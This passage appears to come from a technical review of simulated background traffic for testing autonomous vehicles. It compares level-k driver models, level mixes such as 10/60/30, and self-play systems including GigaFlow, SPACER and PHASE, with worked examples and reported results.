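Their level-0 rule brakes in the same cases as the 2016 rule, but it also accelerates when the car ahead is far away, or at nominal distance and moving away. The reward again combines safety, speed, headway and effort, but it penalises crashes rather than safe-zone violations. In the 2016 model, the effort penalty for a lane change is the same as for ordinary braking. Here it is four times the penalty for ordinary braking and twice the penalty for hard braking. With the other terms equal, a level-1 driver in the later model has less reason to overtake. Albaba and Yildiz report lower crash rates than in earlier simulators and attribute them to the drivers' wider view, which leaves fewer blind spots.

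### How faults travel up the levels

A level-1 driver that trains among cars that never change lanes cannot learn how to respond when another car cuts in. A level-2 driver then trains among copies of this driver and adapts to their weaknesses as if all drivers had them. Each higher level adapts to the level below it in the same way.

Chance habits from one training run can spread in the same way. The clearest measurement comes from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which trained five levels in sequence to play a card game. In Hanabi, partners see each other's cards but not their own and must communicate through a limited number of hints. A level-5 player lost all its points in 0.4% of games with the level-4 player it had trained with, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 players from other runs of the same procedure. It had adapted to arbitrary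 signals that only its own partner used. Drivers rely less on private signals than Hanabi players do, so the effect in traffic may be smaller. Still, it would be sensible to train each level several times and check that drivers from different runs can share a road.

Cui and colleagues reduced the 19.8% to 0.6% by training all the levels at once. Each level then practises with a partner whose behaviour keeps changing, so it cannot come to depend on one set of habits. This gives up only some of the simplicity of a fixed training environment, because each level still learns only from the one below.

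As in the two-car game, a driver suited to one level of traffic can fail in another. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) trained drivers to join a busy highway from a ramp and tested them in different traffic. Their level-1 driver collided in 1.5% of runs among level-0 cars, but in 20.7% among copies of itself. In an even mix of levels 0 to 3, it collided in 37.1% of runs, and in nine out of ten of these collisions it ran into the car ahead. Higher-level drivers were less affected. The level-2 driver collided in 2.3% of runs in level-1 traffic and 6.9% among its own copies. These results are for selected drivers, since for each level Köprülü and Yıldız kept whichever of the last five saved versions crashed least among its own copies.

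Bouton and colleagues therefore train each new driver in a mixture of all the lower levels, which is closer to the cognitive hierarchy than to strict level-k reasoning. Their level-3 and level-5 merging drivers did better than the level-1 driver in higher-level traffic, even when it included levels they had not trained with. Level 5 was hardly better than level 3. All three succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but every trained driver had a collision rate above 2%. In Hanabi, however, Cui and colleagues found that players trained with all lower levels scored lower than players trained only with the level below, both with unfamiliar partners and with a program that imitates people. They suspect that the mixture contained too many weak partners. Whether a mixture helps may depend on how weak its lowest levels are.

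### Rare situations and unintended rewards

Dangerous moments are rare in training, and both highway models handle rare cases poorly. In the 2016 model, some of the 177,147 cases come up too seldom for the program to learn a response. Li and colleagues assign the level-0 rule to these rare cases because it is cautious. A driver labelled level 2 can therefore follow the level-0 rule in an unusual situation and brake without considering what others may do. Testers may learn little about strategic driving from a collision in such a moment.

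A neural network doesn't need such a fallback because it returns values for every situation, but those values can be badly wrong. Cui and colleagues found that when the level-5 Hanabi players lost everything with unfamiliar partners, more than 90% of those losses came from playing a card that their network rated as good while it rated the safe alternatives as bad.

Learners can also settle into behaviour the designer did not intend. In the ramp simulation of Köprülü and Yıldız, learners sometimes stopped to wait for a gap and remained stopped after the traffic had started moving again. The reward includes penalties for remaining on the ramp and for stopping unnecessarily, and random exploration eventually got the learners moving. A merging driver's boldness comes partly from its beliefs about other drivers and partly from penalties that keep it from getting stuck, so a tester who sees it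 force its way into a gap cannot tell which is responsible.

### A better driver at the bottom

Designers have considerable freedom in choosing level 0. Köprülü and Yıldız list earlier models in which it acts at random, repeats a single action, or follows rules based on experience. Sarkar and colleagues question whether such simple behaviour is a good starting point for modelling traffic. People adjust what they do as a situation changes, and it's unclear why a driver would stick to a rule that ignores those changes.

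Their solution is a driver with two modes and its own threshold for how much safety it needs. In the accommodating mode, the driver follows the give-way rule that matched most human decisions at intersections, waiting if that seems safe enough and otherwise going. In the non-accommodating mode, it goes if some way of going is safe enough and otherwise waits. Both modes respond to the changing situation without considering anyone else's aims, so the driver still counts as level 0. The driver can also switch modes, for example out of impatience. A level-1 driver rules out thresholds that don't fit the other car's actions, much as the robust driver does, and responds to what that car might still do.

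In the intersection recordings, the two modes together accounted for every human decision, which Sarkar and colleagues take as evidence that the modes suit level-0 drivers well. But having only two manoeuvres and an adjustable threshold weakens this evidence, because almost any decision would fit at least one of the modes. The model also doesn't specify when or why a driver switches modes, so it describes past behaviour better than it predicts future behaviour. A simulator would need a rule for switching before it could include such drivers.

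Sarkar and colleagues built only a level-1 driver on top of this base and did not test it on highways. In a merging test, an accommodating follower would open a gap and a non-accommodating one would close it, so a learner would meet both from the start. Bouton and colleagues use a simpler approach to similar effect. Each of their level-0 drivers follows an extended version of the IDM with a randomly chosen level of cooperation between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it yields to a car moving into its path. They drew these values uniformly, so their level-1 driver learned to merge among drivers who yield half the time on average, which may not match how often real drivers yield.

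## Mixing levels in one stream of traffic

Each driver policy is trained in traffic of a single level, but real highways mix drivers of different levels. Simulator designers therefore put several trained policies on the same road, where the drivers react to one another but no longer learn. The designers choose the share of cars at each level, called the level mix.

### Setting up a run

Each run of Li and colleagues' 2016 highway model starts from random draws. For each car, the program picks a lane and a position along it, keeping cars at least 30 metres apart, and draws a starting speed from the allowed range. It also assigns the car a level, which fixes its policy for the whole run. In each time step, every car observes its surroundings, draws an action from the probabilities in its policy, and moves. The run ends after 200 seconds, or earlier if another vehicle enters the test vehicle's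 safe zone.

The 30-metre rule keeps the starting positions fair. Li and colleagues set the limit for "close" at 21 metres because a driver who brakes hard at that distance can still avoid a violation, even at the largest possible difference in speed. A car that starts 30 metres behind another therefore always has room to react.

The order in which the program processes cars within a time step also matters. In a one-second step, a car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres, which is more than the whole "close" range, so the program should collect every driver's action before it moves any car. The published pseudocode observes, decides and moves for each car before going on to the next. If a simulator followed this literally, later drivers would see the earlier cars in their new positions.

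### The 10/60/30 mix and its origin

In their mixed-traffic tests, Li and colleagues make 10% of the background drivers level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how the three types behave in this simulator. Level-0 cars are the most conservative. Level-1 cars, the majority in the mixed-traffic tests, are the most aggressive, driving faster and changing lanes often. Level-2 cars fall in between.

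Li and colleagues based these percentages on a study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues of people's first attempts at coordination games, not on traffic data. Those games reward matching choices, whereas two drivers who want the same gap do better if they choose differently. Even in those games, level-k models were usually not the most accurate. Models also fit the data better when they assumed that each player treats the others as if they all chose alike, but the highway drivers train among cars that choose separately.

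Other laboratory work partly supports the mix. Crawford and colleagues report that the estimated shares are fairly stable across settings, with most people at levels 1 and 2, and perhaps 3. Since hardly anyone in these experiments plays at level 0, even 10% may be too many. But Crawford and colleagues also call for more research on whether the estimates carry over between types of game.

A bigger problem is that "level 1" means something different on the highway. In most experiments, a level-1 player responds to players who choose at random, while on the highway it responds to cars that brake and never change lanes. In the two-car game, this difference alone changed the level-1 driver's choice from moving to staying. So even if 60% of people in a laboratory are level 1, it doesn't follow that 60% of drivers are aggressive.

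Other mixes are just as easy to defend, such as the 28/41/31 split that a level-3 driver expects in the cognitive hierarchy model. With this split, a level-1 test vehicle in the two-car game would collide in 41% of encounters instead of 60%.

### What crowding does to the odds

A driver in the 2016 model observes at most five cars, and in dense traffic there are often five in view. If the program draws each car's level independently from the 10/60/30 mix, at least one of those five is level 1 about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵).

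The table compares this with a road where only one of 20 background cars is strategic and the program places that car at random.

| Cars in view | 10/60/30 mix: at least one level-1 car | 10/60/30 mix: at least two level-1 cars | One strategic car among 20: chance that it is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 65% | 15% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

In crowded mixed traffic, the test vehicle nearly always has several level-1 neighbours, which may compete with one another as well as with the test vehicle. The other road has only one strategic car, so two strategic neighbours can never come into conflict there, even if a designer places that car beside the test vehicle or it ends up there during a long run.

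A level-1 car nearby doesn't always cause trouble, since it has little reason to change lanes when the road ahead is clear. The mix also varies from run to run if the program draws each car's level separately. With 20 background cars, the number of level-1 drivers averages 12 and is between 8 and 16 in 96% of runs. About one run in eight has no level-0 car at all. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a mix, and Li and colleagues simulate 10,000 runs for each number of cars.

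By the same arithmetic, almost every strategic driver in the mix is acting on a false belief about its neighbours. A level-1 driver assumes that they are all level 0, which is true of five neighbours in only one case in 100,000. A level-2 driver assumes that all five are level 1, which is true in 8% of cases.

### A lane change caused by a hidden car

Li and colleagues trace many safe-zone violations in their mixed traffic to two patterns, one of which begins with a car that the test vehicle can't see. An example with invented numbers shows how this pattern works under their model's rules. All distances are between the centres of the cars.

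The test vehicle drives in the middle lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The first car ahead is 24 metres away and travels at 18 m/s (65 km/h). A second, even slower car is 30 metres beyond the first. The second car is within the 63-metre limit of sight, but the test vehicle doesn't register it because drivers in this model register only the nearest car ahead in each lane. The first car doesn't register the test vehicle directly behind it either.

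The left lane is clear, and both drivers move into it at the same moment, the test vehicle to pass the car ahead and that car to pass the hidden one. Neither driver can abort the lane change, which takes two seconds. In that time the test vehicle gains 14 metres, so it arrives in the left lane only 10 metres behind the other car. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it closes in by another 7²/(2 × 5) = 4.9 metres before the speeds match. That leaves about 5 metres between the two centres, which counts as a violation because each safe zone is 6 metres long.

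If the car ahead had been level 0, it would have braked and stayed in its lane, and the test vehicle would have passed it. Without the hidden car, which the test vehicle has no information about, even a level-1 driver would have had little reason to change lanes.

One strategic driver directly ahead is enough to cause this conflict. With one strategic car placed at random among 20, any given car has a 5% chance of being the strategic one, while in the 10/60/30 mix it has a 60% chance of being level 1. Longer chains need more strategic drivers. For example, the hidden car may be slow because another car has just cut in front of it, perhaps to avoid a slower one.

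Part of the problem is that the model has a limited view, while most people check their mirrors before pulling out. The drivers built by Albaba and Yildiz have a wider view but the same blind spot. But Li and colleagues point out that the situation is dangerous for people too, and that many real accidents happen because drivers misjudge what others might do.

### What "strategic" means once the cars are moving

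Albaba and Yildiz describe their approach as producing traffic in which drivers of different levels all make strategic decisions simultaneously. They contrast this with conventional models of crowded traffic, in which one or two drivers are strategic and the rest follow predefined policies, but the difference is smaller than their description suggests.

The trained policies, like the level-0 rule, stay fixed during a run. They count as strategic only because of how a program derived them. "Simultaneously" means only that all the cars act in the same time step.

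A level-2 driver also treats the test vehicle as one more level-1 car, whatever software controls it. If a developer replaces a cautious planner with an aggressive one, nearby level-2 drivers react to the vehicle's new positions and speeds but still assume it is a level-1 car. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish single-agent methods, which model the behaviour of one vehicle, from multi-agent methods, which capture how vehicles influence each other. Level-k traffic has features of both, because only one driver learns at a time during training but all drivers influence each other in the finished simulation.

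One driver in ten always follows the level-0 rule, which is not strategic. The level-1 and level-2 drivers also fall back on it in rare situations, which Li and colleagues define in their 2021 chapter as those visited fewer than 20 times during training. Such situations may be more common in mixed traffic than in training, because each driver trained among cars of only one level.

Albaba and Yildiz's own simulations don't mix levels in the surrounding traffic. They put one level-1 driver among level-0 cars, one level-2 driver among level-1 cars, and one level-3 driver among level-2 cars, with 75 to 125 cars on the ring road. The level-1 simulation has one strategic driver surrounded by rule-following cars, which is the conventional arrangement they criticise. In the other two, every car runs a trained policy, but the neighbours are always of the level the driver expects. The simulations show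 that more than a hundred trained drivers can share a road, but they don't test how a driver copes with levels it has not trained for, which is the main reason to mix levels in a test.

### Mixing driving styles

Drivers who reason equally deeply may still want different things. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes level-k cars with different driving styles at intersections without traffic lights. In *CHARMS*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a three-lane highway, training one level-1 driver and then eight level-2 drivers with different styles.

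Each style combines a preference for safety or speed with one of four attitudes to other drivers: competitive, egoistic, prosocial or altruistic. The attitude determines how much the reward depends on the effect on others. The program measures this effect by using the IDM to calculate how much more or less the cars behind would accelerate after each action. Wang and colleagues then fine-tune all eight policies on HighD, a set of recordings of human drivers on German highways.

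Two parameters control the shares of the styles. If x₁ is the number of the attitude and x₂ indicates safety or speed, the probability of a style is

$$P(x_1,x_2)=\text{Poisson}(x_1;\tau)\times\text{Binomial}(x_2;\beta).$$

Suppose the attitudes are numbered 0 to 3 in the order above and their shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. At τ = 1.5, 24% of drivers are competitive, 36% egoistic, 27% prosocial and 13% altruistic. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the competitive share to 61%. The second factor is random, with odds set by β, so at β = 0.5 half the drivers with each attitude prefer safety and half prefer speed.

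Wang and colleagues borrow the Poisson distribution from the cognitive hierarchy model, where it describes steps of reasoning rather than attitudes to other drivers. It is a convenient way to vary the simulated traffic, but it is not an estimate of the mix of drivers on real roads.

Wang and colleagues tested how background traffic affects a car driven by the IDM, using five kinds of traffic with 1,800 runs of 20 seconds in each. In CHARMS traffic, an average of 2.17 interacting vehicles were within 30 metres of the test vehicle, compared with 2.00 in rule-following traffic. The test vehicle's speed varied almost twice as much. Its time to collision (the time until impact if both cars keep their speeds) fell below three seconds with a frequency of 1.2%, and never did in the other four kinds of traffic.

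CHARMS traffic was easier by at least one measure, the test vehicle's rate of harsh acceleration, which was 0.15, compared with 0.27 in earlier level-k traffic and 0.39 among cars trained to imitate people. The earlier level-k drivers lacked both the mix of styles and the fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the mix. A run with CHARMS drivers of a single style would help separate the two effects.

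The eight styles are also fairly similar. When each drove alone among IDM cars, average speeds ranged from 27.4 to 30.9 m/s and average distances to the car ahead from 29.5 to 31.9 metres. Harsh acceleration differed more, with rates from 0.06 to 0.21. Changing each style's share of the traffic may therefore affect how abruptly the traffic moves more than how fast cars drive or how closely they follow each other.

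Wang and colleagues also report that CHARMS traffic matched the HighD recordings more closely than the other four kinds did, in speeds while following another car and in distances during lane changes. This is weaker evidence of realism because they had fine-tuned the drivers on the same dataset.

### Changing level during an encounter

Drawing levels or styles at the start of a run assumes that drivers never adapt. Köprülü and Yıldız object that people do adjust to the drivers around them. In their model, a "dynamic" driver chooses a level anew every half second. They first train level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers in the usual way. A second network then learns which of the three to use in each situation, and the chosen policy supplies the actual driving action. The probability that the dynamic driver takes action a in situation s is

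$$\pi^{\text{dyn}}(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(k\mid s)\,\pi^{k}(a\mid s),$$

where P(k | s) is the probability of choosing level k.

The dynamic driver trains in mixed traffic, with the other cars' levels drawn at random from 0 to 3. Köprülü and Yıldız tested it on a road with one main lane and an entry ramp, modelled on the I-80 highway in California. They ran 150 simulations at each of seven traffic sizes, from 4 to 28 cars. In the mixed traffic, all four levels were equally likely, so it had many more level-0 cars than the 10/60/30 mix. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

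| Driver | Traffic one level lower | Traffic of its own type | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Dynamic | – | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Mixed traffic is not always harder than single-level traffic. The level-2 driver collided less often in the mix than among other level-2 cars, perhaps because the mix contained many of the kind of car it had trained with. The level-1 driver did much worse, colliding in 37.1% of runs. If that rate were simply the average over four kinds of single-level traffic, the driver would have to collide in about 63% of runs among level-2 and level-3 cars. Köprülü and Yıldız give no results for those pairings, so the mixture itself may have created some of the conflicts.

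The dynamic driver clearly had the fewest collisions, but it was the only one that had trained in mixed traffic. A driver trained in the same mix to accelerate, brake and merge directly, without choosing levels, might do just as well, but Köprülü and Yıldız compared the dynamic driver only with the three fixed levels. They also suggest that its low collision rate among its own copies reflects more realistic traffic, but the gap between 1.2% and 1.5% is about three collisions in 1,050 runs, which could easily be chance.

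The dynamic driver chooses its level using only what it observes at that moment, such as distances, speeds and how much of the ramp is left. It keeps no record of whether the car beside it has just yielded or closed a gap, so it doesn't adapt to individual drivers.

Other researchers have built drivers that do use this information, by keeping a running estimate of another driver's level. Suppose such a driver starts from the 10/60/30 mix and watches a neighbour that has a chance to change lanes. Assume that level-0 drivers never take such a chance, level-1 drivers take it half the time and level-2 drivers take it 20% of the time. If the neighbour stays in its lane, the probability that it is level 1 falls from 60% to

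$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.1\times1+0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.8}\approx 47\%.$$

After a second missed chance it falls to 34%, and level 2 becomes the most likely at 43%. If the neighbour had changed lanes at the first chance, the probability of level 1 would have risen to 83%.

Köprülü and Yıldız note that earlier drivers of this kind handled only two vehicles at a time and would be hard to extend to crowded roads. If each neighbour can have one of four levels, five neighbours have 1,024 possible combinations of levels. The dynamic driver avoids this problem by ignoring what each neighbour did earlier, and can drive among 27 other cars.

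## Traffic in which all vehicles learn together

In self-play, every vehicle runs the same policy, which keeps learning while they all drive. Unlike level-k traffic, self-play doesn't require a hand-written rule for level 0, a separate training run for each higher level, or a decision about how to mix the levels.

### One network, many drivers

A round of self-play has five steps:

1. The program places cars on a simulated road and gives each one a destination.
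2. At every time step, one neural network takes each car's observation in turn and returns an action for it. All the cars then move at once.
3. Each car receives its own reward, and the program pools the experience of all the cars.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.
5. All the cars switch to the adjusted network, and the next round begins.

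The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Although the cars share a network, each one observes only its own surroundings and receives its own reward rather than a team reward.

Steps 3 and 5 are where self-play departs from level-k training, in which a single car learns while the others keep a frozen policy. In the formula for what happens next, the current policy π with parameters θ takes the place of the frozen one:

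$$P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\Bigl[\prod_j \pi_\theta(b_j\mid s)\Bigr]\,F(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Every update to θ now changes the right-hand side too, so the learner loses the fixed problem that freezing provided.

| | Training against frozen levels | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that learn | one | all |
| Other cars' policy during training | fixed | changes with every update |
| Starting point | a hand-written rule | nearly random driving |
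| What a finished driver assumes about others | they are one level lower | they drive as it does |

In self-play, the traffic gets harder as the driver gets better. *TerraZero* (2026), a self-play system, describes this as an automatic curriculum. Unlike a level-1 driver, a self-play driver encounters cut-ins during training, as soon as its copies start making them.

After training, self-play drivers also have more accurate beliefs about their neighbours. In the 10/60/30 mix, almost every strategic driver is wrong about its neighbours, whereas a self-play driver among its own copies is right about all of them except the test vehicle, which it treats as another copy.

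### Giving each driver its own reward

If all the copies had the same reward, the traffic would be uniform. GigaFlow, the best-known self-play system, avoids this through reward conditioning (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). At the start of an episode, it draws separate reward weights for each car. The weight on collisions, for example, can fall anywhere between 0 and 3. The network receives these weights among its inputs and learns to drive for any combination of them. After training, a tester can fix the weights to get a particular kind of driver without retraining.

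Each car has access to its own weights but not its neighbours', so it must cope with drivers whose caution it cannot observe. Some of these drivers run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. GigaFlow also occasionally blinds up to 5% of cars to other vehicles and causes up to 10% to brake sharply at random moments.

Distelzweig and colleagues use the same method to create aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. A simplified example with their weights shows the effect. Suppose a car driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) can reach a goal worth 1 only by forcing its way into a gap, and that doing so breaks a comfort limit for five time steps. A collision costs the car the goal and a penalty equal to its collision weight w plus a tenth of its speed, or w + 1 in this case. With collision risk p and comfort weight c, the expected reward for taking the gap is

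$$(1-p)-p\,(w+1)-5c,$$

which is positive if p is below (1 − 5c)/(2 + w).

| Driver | Must reach the goal below | Collision weight w | Comfort weight c | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 108 km/h | 0.2 | 0 | 45% |
| Normal | 72 km/h | 3.0 | 0.05 | 15% |
| Cautious | 18 km/h | 3.0 | 0.1 | 10% |

The trained drivers would accept less risk than this, because a collision removes the car from the simulation and ends its chance of later rewards. The cautious driver is slow mostly because of the speed condition, which gives it no reward for reaching a goal at more than 18 km/h.

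When Distelzweig and colleagues tested each driver among IDM cars, the aggressive driver collided most often. The cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. So testers cannot assume that raising the weights for caution makes a driver safer.

The weights also don't all matter equally. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and compared the resulting paths in several recorded scenes. A car's preferred position within its lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close it had to come to its goal. The collision weight was not among the six most influential. It may matter more where cars compete for a gap, but a wide range of weights doesn't guarantee equally varied behaviour in conflicts.

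These drivers differ in their rewards, like the driving styles in CHARMS, but not in how many steps they reason ahead. Self-play has no counterpart to a level-1 driver that wrongly assumes everyone else will stay in lane. If real conflicts often start with such mistakes, varying the rewards alone may not reproduce them.

### GigaFlow's 1.6 billion kilometres

GigaFlow's simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. That amounts to about 9,500 years of driving and a trillion steps. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000. Albaba and Yildiz trained each of their levels on at most 500,000 steps, which GigaFlow simulates in less than half a second.

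One test shows how driving improves with more training. An obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway, and every car runs the same policy. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes, which is the manoeuvre a highway test is about. After ten billion, cars from the farthest lane sometimes got through, and after 100 billion all of them did so reliably.

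The finished policy beat the best earlier results on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. On the largest, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided five. They attributed the rest to other cars' actions, such as swerving into it, or to scenes that began with a collision already under way, usually with a pedestrian.

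In the GigaFlow test, cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the US human average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the traffic was very different. All 50 cars in the test were copies of one policy, with weights that put safety first. They drove on urban roads at up to 72 km/h, and the testers had removed the random disturbances used in training. Human drivers share the road with people who are tired, drunk or in a hurry. The result shows that careful copies can share a road for a very long time without an incident, which is useful in background traffic, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would crash among human drivers, let alone on a highway.

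In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained drivers similar to GigaFlow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using networks about a tenth the size. Their two models scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA test routes, compared with GigaFlow's 93. The model with fewer collisions hit other road users about as rarely as GigaFlow did, and much of the gap came from missed turns, traffic lights and stop signs. That model also had only 57 years of driving experience, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method works at full scale.

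Their drivers exposed a weakness in the reward. They were penalized for running a red light only if they crossed the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. GigaFlow seems to use a very similar rule, but its drivers committed few such violations, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

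### Simulators fast enough for self-play

Self-play on this scale requires a fast simulator. GigaFlow represents vehicles as rectangles and roads as sets of lines, and it renders no camera images. It runs thousands of worlds in parallel, and because all the cars share one network, it can compute their actions in a single batch. It also discards about 80% of its experience, mostly uneventful driving that would hardly change the policy, and this more than doubles the speed of training.

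GigaFlow's simulator is not public, but two open-source simulators, GPUDrive and PufferDrive, have given other researchers similar speed. GPUDrive runs on graphics processors at around a million steps per second. PufferDrive, written in the programming language C, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues used it to train a policy for 100 billion steps in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

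Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that an earlier simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second. At that rate, 100 billion steps would take more than a year and a half, and GigaFlow's trillion steps would take almost 16 years.

*Pictura* (2026) points out a drawback of this speed: the cars act on exact information about their surroundings that on-board sensors can hardly supply. This is a serious problem for installing the policy in a real car. It matters less for background traffic, which never needs a camera, although simulated drivers with perfect information will not overlook a car in the next lane as people do.

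### Safe among their own kind

The two-car game shows how copies of a policy can learn to drive safely together and still be dangerous to others. If both copies move with probability p, moving into the empty lane has an expected reward 1 − 11p higher than staying. Training therefore raises p when it is below 1/11 and lowers it when it is above, so the policy settles near the mixed equilibrium.

This changes if the network's input shows whether its car is on the left or the right. Suppose that, by chance, the left car moves 10% of the time and the right car 8%. For the left car, moving is then worth 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 more than staying, while for the right car the difference is 1 − 1.1 = −0.10. Training therefore makes the left car move more often and the right car less often, which widens the difference between them. In the end the left car always goes and the right car always waits, with no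 collisions and no unused gaps.

A second training run that happens to start with the opposite imbalance ends with the opposite convention. Each policy always succeeds among its own copies. But a left car from the first run always collides with a right car from the second, and if the policies swap sides, both cars wait forever.

In a two-player game like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from games of roughly this kind, and that driving probably isn't one. Drivers also need to coordinate, and there may be many ways to do so. Cornelisse and colleagues add that a car rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

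Measurements support the concern. The self-play drivers trained by Distelzweig and colleagues almost never collided with copies of themselves but collided far more often with IDM cars, and longer training did not close the gap. But GigaFlow did well among the rule-following cars in all three benchmarks, so its varied rewards and enormous amount of experience seem to reduce the problem.

Driving conventions that people don't follow can cause false alarms in testing. If the background cars drive as though the car on the right will wait, a test vehicle may crash when it merges from the right as a competent person would. The crash would be weak evidence of how the vehicle would perform on a real road.

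### Anchoring the drivers to human behaviour

One way to make self-play traffic look normal is to keep adding reward terms, of which GigaFlow has nine. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this approach laborious and fragile. The alternative is to first train a model of human driving on recordings, then keep the self-play policy close to it.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *SPACER*, do this in two ways. Their reference model, π_ref, gives the probability that a human driver would take each action in the present situation. The driver's reward includes a bonus for human-like actions,

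$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

and training also subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

$$D = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Here s is the whole scene, which the reference model observes, and o is the part of it that the driver observes.

Suppose the model predicts that a person would hold speed with 90% probability, ease off with 9% and cut into a gap with 1%. Holding speed then adds log 0.9 = −0.1 to the reward (before multiplying by α), and cutting in adds log 0.01 = −4.6. A driver that holds speed half the time and cuts in the other half has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.7.

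The bonus is part of the reward, so the driver also learns to avoid situations that would later force it into an unusual action. But the bonus alone favours holding speed every time, because that is the most likely action. The divergence is zero only if the driver reproduces the full 90/9/1 split, including the occasional cut-in.

Chang and colleagues trained their simulated drivers in GPUDrive on 10,000 recorded scenes. In the closest of several attempts, the drivers' paths differed from the recorded ones by an average of 4.1 metres, compared with 12.7 metres for plain self-play. The collision rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.8% for plain self-play, so the anchor made the drivers more human-like without making them clearly safer. The small network simulates about nine times as many scenes per second as the large imitation models it learns from.

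Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data an anchor needs. They used a minimal reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a divergence penalty but no bonus. Their penalty swaps the two policies in the formula, so it penalizes a driver most for neglecting something people often do. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

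They then placed each policy among replayed human drivers and counted the collisions it caused. The policy trained by plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With an anchor built from just 30 minutes of human driving, the rate fell to 0.7%, and with three hours it was 0.6%. The anchored drivers were also less rushed, taking an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. The share of collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury fell from 23% to 2%.

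In the same results, however, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the 30-minute anchor, so the share completed without a collision or road departure was almost the same (96.8% compared with 96.7%). In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored drivers still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases. Replayed drivers also cannot react, so the test can measure whether a policy fits around human paths but not whether people would understand its intentions.

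Anchoring simulated drivers to recorded behaviour may also limit what a tester can find. *TerraZero* criticises an earlier method of this kind for keeping drivers close to the recordings when self-play could have explored beyond them. Recordings contain few near-crashes, so the human model is probably least reliable in the situations that matter most for safety.

### Self-play on the highway

Most self-play traffic simulations are set in cities, and some newer ones add other kinds of road user. *SHRED* (2026), for example, gives pedestrians and cyclists their own laws of motion. Highway simulations must cover a much wider range of speeds and vehicles that handle very differently. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PHASE, a system built for these conditions. Its single policy drives both cars and articulated trucks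 at up to 144 km/h.

Each vehicle receives a destination, a target speed, its type and size, and a limit on how sharply it can change its acceleration. All vehicles share the same reward weights. A tester can therefore specify a fast car or a sluggish truck, but cannot directly specify a driver that gives less weight to avoiding collisions.

PHASE trains on artificial scenes placed on 22 stretches of US highway. Late in training, the densest scenes average 200 slow vehicles and the emptiest average 32 fast ones. If every vehicle's experience counted equally, each of the densest scenes would influence the policy about six times as much as each of the emptiest, so the program divides each scene's contribution by its number of vehicles. Over the course of training, it also adds traffic and lane changes, raises the penalties for crashing, and phases out a reward for progress towards the destination.

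Qiu and colleagues tested the policy on 512 ten-second scenes from German highways, each with at least one lane change. Vehicles reached their destinations without causing a collision with another vehicle in 96.3% of cases. An earlier self-play method designed for cities achieved 26.6% after training on the same artificial scenes, and 43.7% when it also used PHASE's network. The changes to the training procedure therefore account for much of the improvement.

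One of those changes is that PHASE penalises only the rear vehicle in a collision, unless neither is clearly behind the other. In the merging scene from the beginning, the test vehicle moves in 15 metres ahead of a faster follower. If a PHASE vehicle made the same move and the follower hit it, PHASE would penalise only the follower. Drivers trained this way may learn to cut in closely and rely on others to brake, and followers may learn to expect it. Qiu and colleagues report that the rule made training more stable, but they don't measure its effect on cut-ins. Their German test cannot settle the question either, because PHASE also drove the surrounding vehicles, and copies that have learned to brake for one another would make close cut-ins look safe.

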